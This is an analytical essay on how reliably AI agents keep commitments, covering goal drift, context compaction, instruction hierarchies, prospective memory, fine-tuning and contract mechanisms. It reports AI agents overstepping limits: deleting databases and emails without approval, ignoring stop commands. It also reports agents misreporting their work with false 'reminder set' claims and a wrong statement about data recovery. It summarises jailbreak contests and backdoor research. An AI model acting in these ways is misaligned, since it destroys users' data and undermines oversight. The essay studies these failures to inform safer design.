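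Much of the theory assumes that agents can already get others to believe their commitments. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* assumes "perfect credibility", for instance because agents can read each other's source code. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists two separate abilities that AI systems might develop: fine-tuning a surrogate goal, and making commitments verifiable with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. An operator today could try to fine-tune a surrogate goal with a few dozen training scenarios, but a threatener would still need some way to check the result.

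## Tests of how long instructions and trained dispositions last

A commitment has to last until it matters, which may be hundreds of messages after the agent made it. The surrogate-goal experiments presented one threat at a time, so they do not show whether a disposition lasts that long.

An instruction in the system prompt, such as the $80 floor, makes some replies more likely but doesn't force the model to obey it. The buyer's arguments, the agent's earlier messages and the task itself also affect the reply, so an instruction can lose influence even while it is still in the prompt. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested this with formatting rules. Models broke the rules more often during demanding tasks, and a reminder just before the answer helped. The task may crowd out the rule in the model's internal representations, but this is still a hypothesis.

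### Holding a goal under pressure

A simulated investment fund provides the clearest comparison between older and newer models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal in the system prompt, such as maximizing profit. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails from stakeholders that favored a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions, but no instruction to change goals. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that went to stocks fitting the original goal, compared with a run without pressure.

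All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some extent. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A firmer prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift considerably. With this prompt, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with a firm prompt and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, all the newer models held their goal for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted.

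In a further test, GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal for 30 steps, and a newer model then took over the conversation with the same system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually seemed to recognize the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. This suggests that one lapse can make the next more likely, because the record of the lapse becomes part of the model's input.

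A model can also break a rule it still remembers. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with strict requirements, then repeatedly asked for changes such as more novelty or an extra component. In a separate copy of the conversation, the models restated the requirements almost perfectly, yet their final proposals often stretched or broke at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, GPT-5.4's rate was 42.1%, so the exact rates are unreliable because they depend heavily on the judge.

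In most of the failures Claude counted, the model stretched a requirement. But human raters found an outright violation in 36.6% of the pressured runs they rated, compared with 7.7% when the model wrote its proposal in one go. A counterparty therefore learns little by asking an agent whether it remembers its promise.

Reminders sometimes help models follow their instructions, but not always. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B returned to its rules as soon as the experimenters restated them. When Kruthof had models review the brief at two checkpoints, some broke fewer requirements and others did not.

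Newer models generally seem to hold instructions better. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models kept an earlier decision when it was included in their input. Six of 12 newer models never reversed it, compared with none of 19 older ones. But current models differ widely. In the 12-turn conversations of *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), DeepSeek-v4-Flash kept all its standing rules, while Gemini-3.1-Pro kept only 62.4%.

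### Promises that drop out of the conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, most scaffolds have the model summarize the work so far, then replace the original messages with the summary. Engineers call this context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that what survives depends on the agent's design, whichever company supplies the model.

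In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and instructed it not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, which replaced its context with a summary. Afterward, when sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary included the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75.

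When the experimenters restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so losing the instruction was only part of the problem.

In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. These tests mostly used small or open-weight models and inserted the instruction into long, unrelated conversations. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, which examined 44 real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of the users' requirements. They lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but more than a third of those about how to work or what to leave alone. A promise not to sell an item to anyone else resembles the requirements that summaries lost most often.

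Salle and colleagues also ran long programming tasks whose opening message contained three rules against cheating. The scaffold's instructions were to keep constraints in summaries, but summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Each summary drew on the previous one, so the losses accumulated. Across the models, the average number of missing rules rose from 0.92 in the first summary to 1.93 in the tenth.

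The scaffold in these runs supplied the system prompt again after every summary, so an operator's instruction, such as an $80 price floor, would stay in the agent's input. A promise the agent made to a buyer would stay only if the summary mentioned it.

The loss of constraints during compaction is fairly easy to fix. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of them with a component that stores them separately and adds them back afterward. The scaffold in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word. But the operator decides whether to include such a component.

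### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to rank instructions by who sent them. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order OpenAI uses: system messages, then messages from the application's developer, then user messages, and finally tool outputs. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A buyer's message normally reaches a selling agent as a user message or a tool output, so it should not be able to override the seller's floor.

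Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking more reliably. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with a higher-ranked rule, and GPT-5-Mini earned a reward when it kept to the rule. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human testers who adapted their approach as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. It did not improve on conflicts between system and developer messages, and a measure of how much users like its responses fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

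Instruction-hierarchy training makes a model give more weight to text from some sources, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow the higher-ranked instruction. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that a model can still give too much weight to a lower-ranked request. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured how often 32 model configurations followed the higher-ranked instruction. The table shows a selection of their results.

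| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

An agent depends on the weaker kind of ranking if its operator counts as the user and it reads the other side's offers through an email tool. Wording also affects compliance. When the user directly asked the model to break the rule, adding text that told the model to ignore attempts to override it raised average compliance with the system prompt from 78.3% to 93.2%.

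Each of these tests contained only one user message, so a high score does not show that a model would keep following a rule throughout a long negotiation. Menon and colleagues found that ranking tests predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the system prompt and the user stated opposite goals, but it was more prone to drift.

Ranking instructions by source also cannot settle a conflict between instructions of equal rank. If an agent has promised the same item to two buyers, for example, the ranking gives it no reason to favor either. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) adds finer levels to address this limitation.

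The most important consequence for commitments is that ranking instructions protects the operator. It helps the agent keep following its instructions when a buyer argues, but it also teaches the agent to put a new instruction from the operator above a promise already made to the buyer.

### Persuasion and unfinished tasks

Customers can sometimes persuade an agent to break its operator's policy. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasion tailored to the policy worked better than generic manipulation, and that simple defenses gave only partial protection.

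How much discretion a policy gives the agent probably affects how well the policy holds. In a pilot with one model for *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the behavior of simulated customers changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to pass a refused request to a manager. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a limit without exceptions would hold better than one that lets the agent refer requests to a manager.

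An agent may also break a rule because it is trying to finish its task. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) gave agents instructions they could carry out only by breaking a documented rule. They broke it in 41.7% of cases when the simulated user questioned them, 53.7% when the user was quiet and 65.3% when the user delegated the decisions. A scaffold that encouraged persistence raised the rate for every model. An operator who tells an agent to close the deal no matter what may therefore unintentionally make it more likely to break its other instructions.

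### Acting when the moment comes

Many promises and nearly all threats are conditional, such as "if you undercut me, I will match your price". To carry one out, the agent has to notice the event and act without anyone prompting it, an ability psychologists call prospective memory.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested agents over a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent continued an everyday activity and decided whether any of its 81 pending tasks was due. Some tasks had a set time, others depended on an event, and others required the agent to check a source such as its email.

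Both missed tasks and wrong actions lower the score. It is twice the number of correct actions, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the wrong actions and the missed tasks. An agent that completes 60 of the 81 tasks and takes 20 wrong actions scores 120/(120 + 20 + 21), or about 75%.

The best of eight setups, which let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for changes, averaged 65.1% across eight models and 79.1% with GPT-5.4. No setup completed more than half of the tasks that carried over to a later day, although there were only seven per run. The setups did no better on tasks that changed after the agent first heard of them. When the agent had to check something other than the clock, even the best setup caught only about one task in six. A threat to match a competitor's price requires this kind of check if nobody tells the agent that the price has changed.

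*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model recognizes, without being prompted, that an earlier remark has become relevant. For example, a user might mention that a cello is in the taxi's trunk and, many messages later, say that they have arrived. In the simplest cases, GPT-4o gave the necessary warning 62.9% of the time and GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, 98.2%. These rates fell to 22.3% and 91.6% when the user made another request at the same moment. In conversations of 100,000 tokens, the models could still recall the facts almost perfectly when asked, but they had become much less likely to act on them unprompted.

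GPT-5.2 also gave unnecessary warnings in 56% of cases where the danger had already passed, compared with 17% for GPT-4o.

False alarms would seriously weaken a threat. In Schelling's formula, a threat works if the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + *X*), where defiance brings the target 1 if unpunished and −*X* if punished. If the agent punishes defiance with probability *d* but also mistakenly punishes compliance with probability *f*, and punishment lowers the target's payoff by the same amount in both cases, the threat works only if *d* − *f* exceeds 1/(1 + *X*).

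In the simplest cases, that difference is about 42 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 46 for GPT-4o. If their behavior carried over to threats, the newer model would deter no better than the older one in those cases, even though it misses almost no reminders. It is doubtful that the behavior would carry over, because an unnecessary reminder does little harm, so a model may reasonably err on the side of giving one.

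A scaffold can help with both kinds of error. In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one that stores each intention with the condition for acting on it, checks new events against that condition, and deletes the intention once the agent has acted, unless it is recurring. The scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on PM-Bench from 0.52 to 0.76 and reduced its false alarms.

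The model still decides whether the condition has been met and how to respond. That flexibility is useful in an assistant, but it lets the agent go back on a threat. If the condition is a date or a published price, a few lines of ordinary code would make a firmer commitment.

### What later training does to a trained disposition

Compaction does not remove a disposition trained into a model's weights, but the disposition can still fade during a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method for training a model to express a chosen concept more strongly. The effect weakened over ten turns, ending with an overall score of 0.75. The score for a version trained on long contexts never fell below 1.33. An operator who wants a lasting disposition should therefore train on long conversations as well as single replies.

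Further training can suppress a behavior quickly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then on text that followed only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the excluded patterns, but the underlying representations of those patterns deteriorated only after much longer training.

Later training can undo a behavior without being designed to. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) changed the behavior of five models by editing their weights, then trained them on other data in which as few as about 0.1% of the examples opposed one of the changes. The paper reports that the original behavior returned even though the edit remained in the weights.

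Such training is likely to be easy for an operator. The experiments in the previous section installed dispositions with 69 scenarios or 400 examples, and reversing them would probably take a similar effort. An operator who has kept the original model can go back to it without retraining.

There is also evidence that trained behavior can be hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with deliberate flaws when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove this behavior. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that further training seemed to erase mathematical skills, but brief training on chat responses unrelated to mathematics restored them. It also cites 2025 work in which knowledge came back after training meant to erase it.

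These results are consistent, because a model can stop showing a behavior while keeping much of what produces it. But they give little assurance to someone relying on a promise. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did not target the hidden trigger, whereas an operator who installed a disposition knows exactly what to train against. A suppressed behavior that might return also does not help a counterparty who needs it at a particular moment.

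### When the operator or provider changes the agent

Tests of a single model do not include the operator. Menon and colleagues came closest to doing so when they rewrote the system prompt partway through a run, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit, apparently because the earlier conversation influenced them more than the new prompt did.

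The operator could probably end this inertia by starting a new conversation, even though it might look like a commitment. The version of Claude that reasons before answering mostly followed the new goal. As models become better at following their current instructions, they may resist a counterparty more firmly and also change course more readily when the operator wants them to.

A provider can unintentionally end a trained disposition by retiring the model that has it. Most operators rent access to a model on the provider's servers, and providers regularly replace old models with new ones. Operators lose access to a fine-tuned version when the provider stops serving it. An operator with a downloadable model can keep the same weights running for years, but can also replace them.

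The agent may behave quite differently on the new model even if the operator keeps the same prompt. Under identical prompts, the models in Kruthof's test differed by more than 85 percentage points in how often they broke requirements they could restate. Salle and colleagues found that a summarizing method that worked for one model could harm another's performance. A counterparty's experience with the old agent is therefore weak evidence of how the new one will behave.

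An operator replacing a model could try to pass on a disposition by training the new model on the old one's output. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten successive generations of models. The original model always showed the trait in the test, but the rate fell to between 53% and 58% in the first generation and to between 18% and 25% by the tenth. Some of the trait still remained, since the model without it showed it in none of 300 responses. If a promise to a counterparty faded at the same rate, it would lose nearly half of its reliability at the first replacement.

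## Promises and standing instructions in everyday use

The durability tests mostly gave agents instructions they could follow, but in everyday use an agent may promise something it has no means of doing. A chatbot that says "I will remind you tomorrow" usually won't run again until the user sends another message, so no reminder will arrive. *Empty Commitments* uses "empty commitment" to mean a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime (the software that starts and runs it) can carry out.

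The agents in the announcement games could have kept their word but often didn't. An empty commitment fails as soon as the agent makes it, because the agent has no means of keeping it, whatever the model is disposed to do later. Operators can therefore detect one immediately by comparing the promise with the agent's configuration. Users usually can't see the configuration, and may, for example, skip setting an alarm because they think the agent has set one.

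### Promises that nothing can carry out

A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the job, as when it offers to email a summary but can't send email. *Empty Commitments* calls this a capability failure. In a temporal failure, as with the reminder, the agent won't be running when the time comes and has no way to schedule anything. In an agentive failure, the agent makes a promise on someone else's behalf, such as "a colleague will call you back", but can't pass the case to a colleague.

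An agent with the right tool can keep a promise to act later, but only if it uses the tool. If it says "I'll remind you at nine" and calls the reminder tool in the same turn, the call schedules the reminder. Without that call, nothing will happen at nine. Some agents even write "Done, reminder set" when they have set nothing.

In the first section's terms, the tool call moves the promise from the conversation into the scaffold. How much of the promise the scaffold carries out depends on the tool. A reminder tool notifies the user without running the model again, while a scheduled task only restarts the agent, and the model must then do the work.

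The experimenters wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", and put them to agents in five setups:

- no tools at all
- basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator
- basic tools and a scheduler
- basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations
- basic tools and a way to pass cases to human staff

The study tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and, separately, OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. A response failed if it contained an empty promise, a feasible promise without the tool call needed to keep it, or a false claim to have done something.

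When the agent had no tools and the prompt didn't say when it would run, 45.9% of the open-weight models' responses failed. The rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its responses, and in 81.6% it declined openly or told the user how to get the result another way.

The 45.9% figure is probably too high. GPT-6.1 Sol also served as the judge, and it tended to count a refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. Even if every disagreement with the human raters is counted in the models' favor, the rate is at least 31.5%. The rate also depends on the mix of requests. Across the ordinary assistant and a customer-support version, the models failed on 82.0% of requests to remember something for next time but on only 18.8% of requests to monitor something. The experimenters wrote just over half of the requests from templates, largely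 to fill the categories where models promise most. On real voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%.

Such promises were rare in older chat logs. After a human check of the flagged cases, *Empty Commitments* estimates that assistants without tools made about 0.39 per 1,000 replies in 2023 and 2024. Few people asked those assistants to do anything later, but people who use agents to monitor prices or follow up on orders will ask more often.

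The agent's role affected how often it made promises on behalf of others. When the open-weight models acted as customer-support agents without tools, they failed less often (30.6%), but 27.3% of their promises were for action by a colleague or team, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant. A firm's customers are likely to rely on such promises. Agents that could open a ticket for human staff made no empty promises of this kind.

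### Three ways to prevent empty promises

The simplest fix is to add a few sentences to the system prompt stating when the agent runs and what it can remember. A stricter version, which the experimenters call a capability card, also includes an instruction to call the right tool immediately or admit that the agent can't help. The third fix checks each finished reply and has the model rewrite any that fail the check.

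| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | About 7% |
| State the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 1.9 points more |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 8.8 points more |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.8 points more |

Stating the facts helped only when the agent could not act later. The card prevented many more empty promises, but it also led agents to decline reminders they could have set. Rewriting had the best results, but they are probably inflated because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and graded them afterward.

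None of the fixes reliably got the models to use the scheduler. Rewriting the reply to remove the promise of a reminder makes it more honest, but the user still doesn't get a reminder. The tool call matters more to a counterparty than the wording of the promise, and someone who sees only the message can't tell whether the agent made the call.

### Who can cancel an agent's promise

A promise that the agent can keep is still worth little if the wrong person can cancel it. In Schelling's example, the seller would have had to pay to dissolve the buyer's bet, but an agent in a group chat may drop a promise just because somebody asks it to.

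*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a simulated workplace. A team member asks the agent to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the agent agrees. Someone then tries to cancel the request. One or twenty steps later, the agent receives an automatic message that the condition holds, and either carries out the request or doesn't.

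Under the study's rule, only the person who received a promise, or someone authorized by that person or by the operator's policy, can cancel it. Rank alone isn't enough, so a manager needs that authorization to cancel a promise made to a subordinate. An agent can break the rule by obeying someone who has no right to cancel, or by carrying out a promise after a valid cancellation. The experimenters measured both errors because an agent that never dropped a promise would avoid the first but always commit the second.

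In half of the episodes, the system prompt included a one-paragraph policy on who could cancel. Each cell in the first two results columns gives the rate without that policy, then the rate with it.

| Model | Acted after a valid cancellation | Dropped the promise after an invalid one, without asking | Dropped it when nobody had canceled (no policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% / 62% | 18% / 13% | 8% |
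| Gemma-4-12B | 53% / 43% | 19% / 5% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% / 25% | 61% / 56% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% / 8% | 64% / 21% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% / 49% | 58% / 24% | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% / 0% | 28% / 1% | 17% |

The last column, where nobody had canceled the promises, is a baseline for the one before it. Llama dropped promises just as often there, so it was mostly forgetting them rather than obeying the wrong person. Some drops also came from a flawed task that asked the agent to post an announcement but left out the text. Several models reasonably asked for the text instead.

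Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma often acknowledged a cancellation and then acted anyway when the condition came up a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did this, but they often obeyed the wrong person. Without a policy, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of cases, respectively, when a colleague of equal rank told them to, mostly without asking the requester. But when a colleague only suggested that the booking was no longer necessary, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the requester in 92% of cases.

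A colleague could also revive a canceled promise. When the requester canceled and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead after all, every model except GPT-6.1 Sol went ahead in at least two-thirds of the cases without a policy.

Some of these responses may not be errors. In many offices, an assistant who hears "don't book the room" from a colleague would reasonably assume that the team had changed its plans. Wei and colleagues accept that a manager's authority is unclear when there is no policy, and they exclude a manager's direct cancellations and hints from their main measures in that condition. The results with the policy are easier to interpret because the agent had a rule to follow, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost perfectly.

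A ledger, in which the agent recorded each promise and any change to it, mostly stopped models from acting on promises that the requester had canceled. The policy didn't prevent this error. With the ledger and no policy, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of this error fell from 67% to 6%, and Gemma's from 53% to 4%. But without a rule about who could cancel, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of cases and then acted on those records. GPT-6 Luna's share of fully correct episodes rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with the policy and the ledger.

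These methods protect a promise from colleagues and bystanders, but not from the operator. Under the study's definition, anyone authorized by the operator's policy can cancel a promise. For example, if a seller's policy lets its sales manager cancel any reservation, an agent that drops a buyer's reservation when the manager asks has acted correctly under that definition.

### Standing instructions that failed

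Many everyday commitments are standing instructions that users give their own agents, such as "ask me first". The user controls the agent and wants the rule to hold, so nobody has a motive to revoke it. Several such rules have still failed in public.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent said he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

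The freeze evidently prohibited changes to the database but left the agent able to make them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The company responded by moving part of the rule from the prompt into the scaffold. It automatically separated developers' test databases from those holding live data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

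A similar failure occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage. When the founder asked the agent why it had done this, it replied, "I violated every principle I was given", according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation.

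That reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterward, in response to an accusing question, and may have produced a plausible confession instead of reporting the actual cause. The Replit agent gave a similar account of itself and was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost hundreds of emails to OpenClaw, an agent that can manage an inbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and the resulting summary omitted her instruction.

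The lost instruction doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when Yue told it to. The screenshot that Willison describes shows her telling it three times in about three minutes while it kept deleting emails. Those messages were new, so the earlier summary can't have removed them. The scaffold may not have passed them to the model while it was working, or the model may have received them but not acted on them. She finally ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down there.

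Afterward, the agent apologized and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent also said it had written the approval rule into its memory. If it had, the promise was backed by a saved rule. But a rule in memory is still text that the model may disobey, as agents sometimes did in the compaction tests even after a reminder.

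Yue called her trust in the agent a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the episode came up at a large technology conference the following month. The researcher Kate Crawford used "accountability laundering" to describe companies avoiding responsibility for harm by blaming an algorithm. An agent's apology could serve the same purpose, because it may sound as though somebody has accepted responsibility but doesn't oblige the operator to repair the damage or change the agent.

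In Freysa, a game run in November 2024, players tried to get an agent to break a rule. The agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency, and its instructions prohibited it from releasing the money, whatever anyone said. Players paid to send it messages, and most of each fee went into the pot. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players made 482 attempts. The last attempt succeeded, and the agent paid out $47,316.

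The rule held against 481 of 482 messages, or 99.8%, but the single failure cost the whole pot. If each message had an independent 1 in 482 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 482 attempts would be 1 − (481/482)^482, or about 63%. Players can also learn from failed attempts, which raises their chance of success above this estimate.

The fees didn't deter players enough. They started at $10 and rose by 0.78% with each message, to about $420 for the last one. At that price, a player needed less than a 1% chance of winning the pot to break even. A firm whose agent can release valuable goods may give customers a similar incentive to try at low odds, and customers normally pay nothing to send another message.

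*APort Vault* (2026) describes a similar contest in which software outside the model also had to authorize each payment, and nobody won the top prize.

### The missing count of instructions that agents kept

Freysa is unusual because the organizers counted the refusals as well as the failure. Nobody knows how many times the Replit, PocketOS and OpenClaw agents, or others like them, asked for approval as instructed, so their failure rate is unknown. The incidents do show that these rules could fail in ordinary use and how much damage one failure could do.

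Larger collections of incidents have the same limitation. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that over 300 cases of AI systems escaping control, lying, ignoring instructions or causing harm came to light in July, nearly twice as many as in June. Agents may have become less reliable, but the rise could also come from more people using them or more people reporting problems. Dramatic failures, such as a deleted database, also tend to get more publicity than minor ones, such as an agent ignoring a rule about file names.

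Success ratings from ordinary use look better, but they don't measure how often agents kept their instructions, because a session can succeed even if the agent breaks a rule. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions 50 or higher for success. The 50 worst sessions scored between 2 and 15.

Many software projects keep a file of standing instructions for coding agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared such files with the code changes that agents submitted in 268 public projects. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions that it could check. For most instructions, compliance was at or near either 0% or 100%.

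The average is therefore little help in predicting whether an agent will follow a particular instruction. An agent may have followed one rule in every previous change but never followed the next rule in the same file. The study could also check only instructions that leave evidence in the submitted code, which probably excludes most rules like "ask before deleting anything". Some of the compliance may not result from the instructions, since an agent might format code the required way without being told.

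## Experiments in which contracts, mediators or shared code enforce the commitment

Agents in the announcement games could break their word without penalty, and many did when they stood to gain. An outside enforcer can penalize broken promises or make them impossible. In most of the experiments below, the experimenters' software enforced commitments by moving points between players, making moves on their behalf or running the programs they had submitted.

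*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this work, gave agents commitment devices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Public Goods games and Harvest, a game where players share a resource that regrows over time. The agents used the devices to reach the best joint outcome in the simpler games, but in Harvest they used them less skilfully and gained less.

### Four ways to support cooperation

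The broadest comparison comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a Public Goods game with three players
- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the returns
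- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower one gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.

Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own points. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the newer models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its choices in most games. The researchers then added one of four such mechanisms.

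With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 point once. If its partner defects from then on, the agent loses 1 point in each later round, of which there are four on average. The agents don't know which round is the last, so they cannot reason backward from it.

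In the reputation setup, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's recent record. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.

*Mediation.* A player can hand its move to a mediator, which chooses according to a rule that everyone knows in advance.

*Contract.* The players agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

Repetition and reputation give an agent a reason to cooperate but leave it free to choose otherwise. Mediation and contracts are commitment devices, because an agent that has delegated its move can't take it back, and an agent that has signed a contract must pay what it owes. Each agent designed and proposed a mediator or a contract, all the agents voted on the proposals, and the software picked one of the most popular. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

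### A contract and a mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In this version of the game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other does.

Suppose both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. The payoffs become:

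| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If A alone defects, it gets 3 − 2 = 1, and B gets 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel out. A now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever B does, so even a selfish player cooperates. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. The contract adds no points to the game, and neither player pays when both cooperate.

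This contract is also harder to dissolve than the bet in Schelling's example, because only B can release A. If B cooperates, A would gain 1 point by defecting without a penalty, while B would lose 2, so A can't offer B enough to make a release worthwhile.

A contract over payments works only if both players sign it. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that players will not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can only commit to payments individually, without the other's consent.

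A good mediator for the same game cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If only one delegates, the other faces a defector and gets at most 1, while the delegator gets what it would have got by defecting itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better when the other player also delegates. If the mediator also cooperated for a lone delegator, the other player could stay out, defect and get 3.

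### Which mechanisms worked

The table shows average welfare across all four games on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, as if users kept switching to the better performers. They did not calculate this for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average welfare | After users switch models |
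|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

This ranking does not follow from game theory alone. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish, rational players could sustain full cooperation under each mechanism, provided that repeated games are likely enough to continue and, for reputation, that players see enough of each other's history. But they could also all reject the contract and defect, and none would gain by changing course alone.

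Contracts outperformed mediation mainly because the weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator that the group had chosen. Once the simulation had reduced the number of these models, contracts and mediation did equally well, and repetition did nearly as well. Capable agents that expect to keep dealing with each other may therefore have little need for a commitment device. The case for one is strongest in one-off deals, where neither repetition nor reputation can help.

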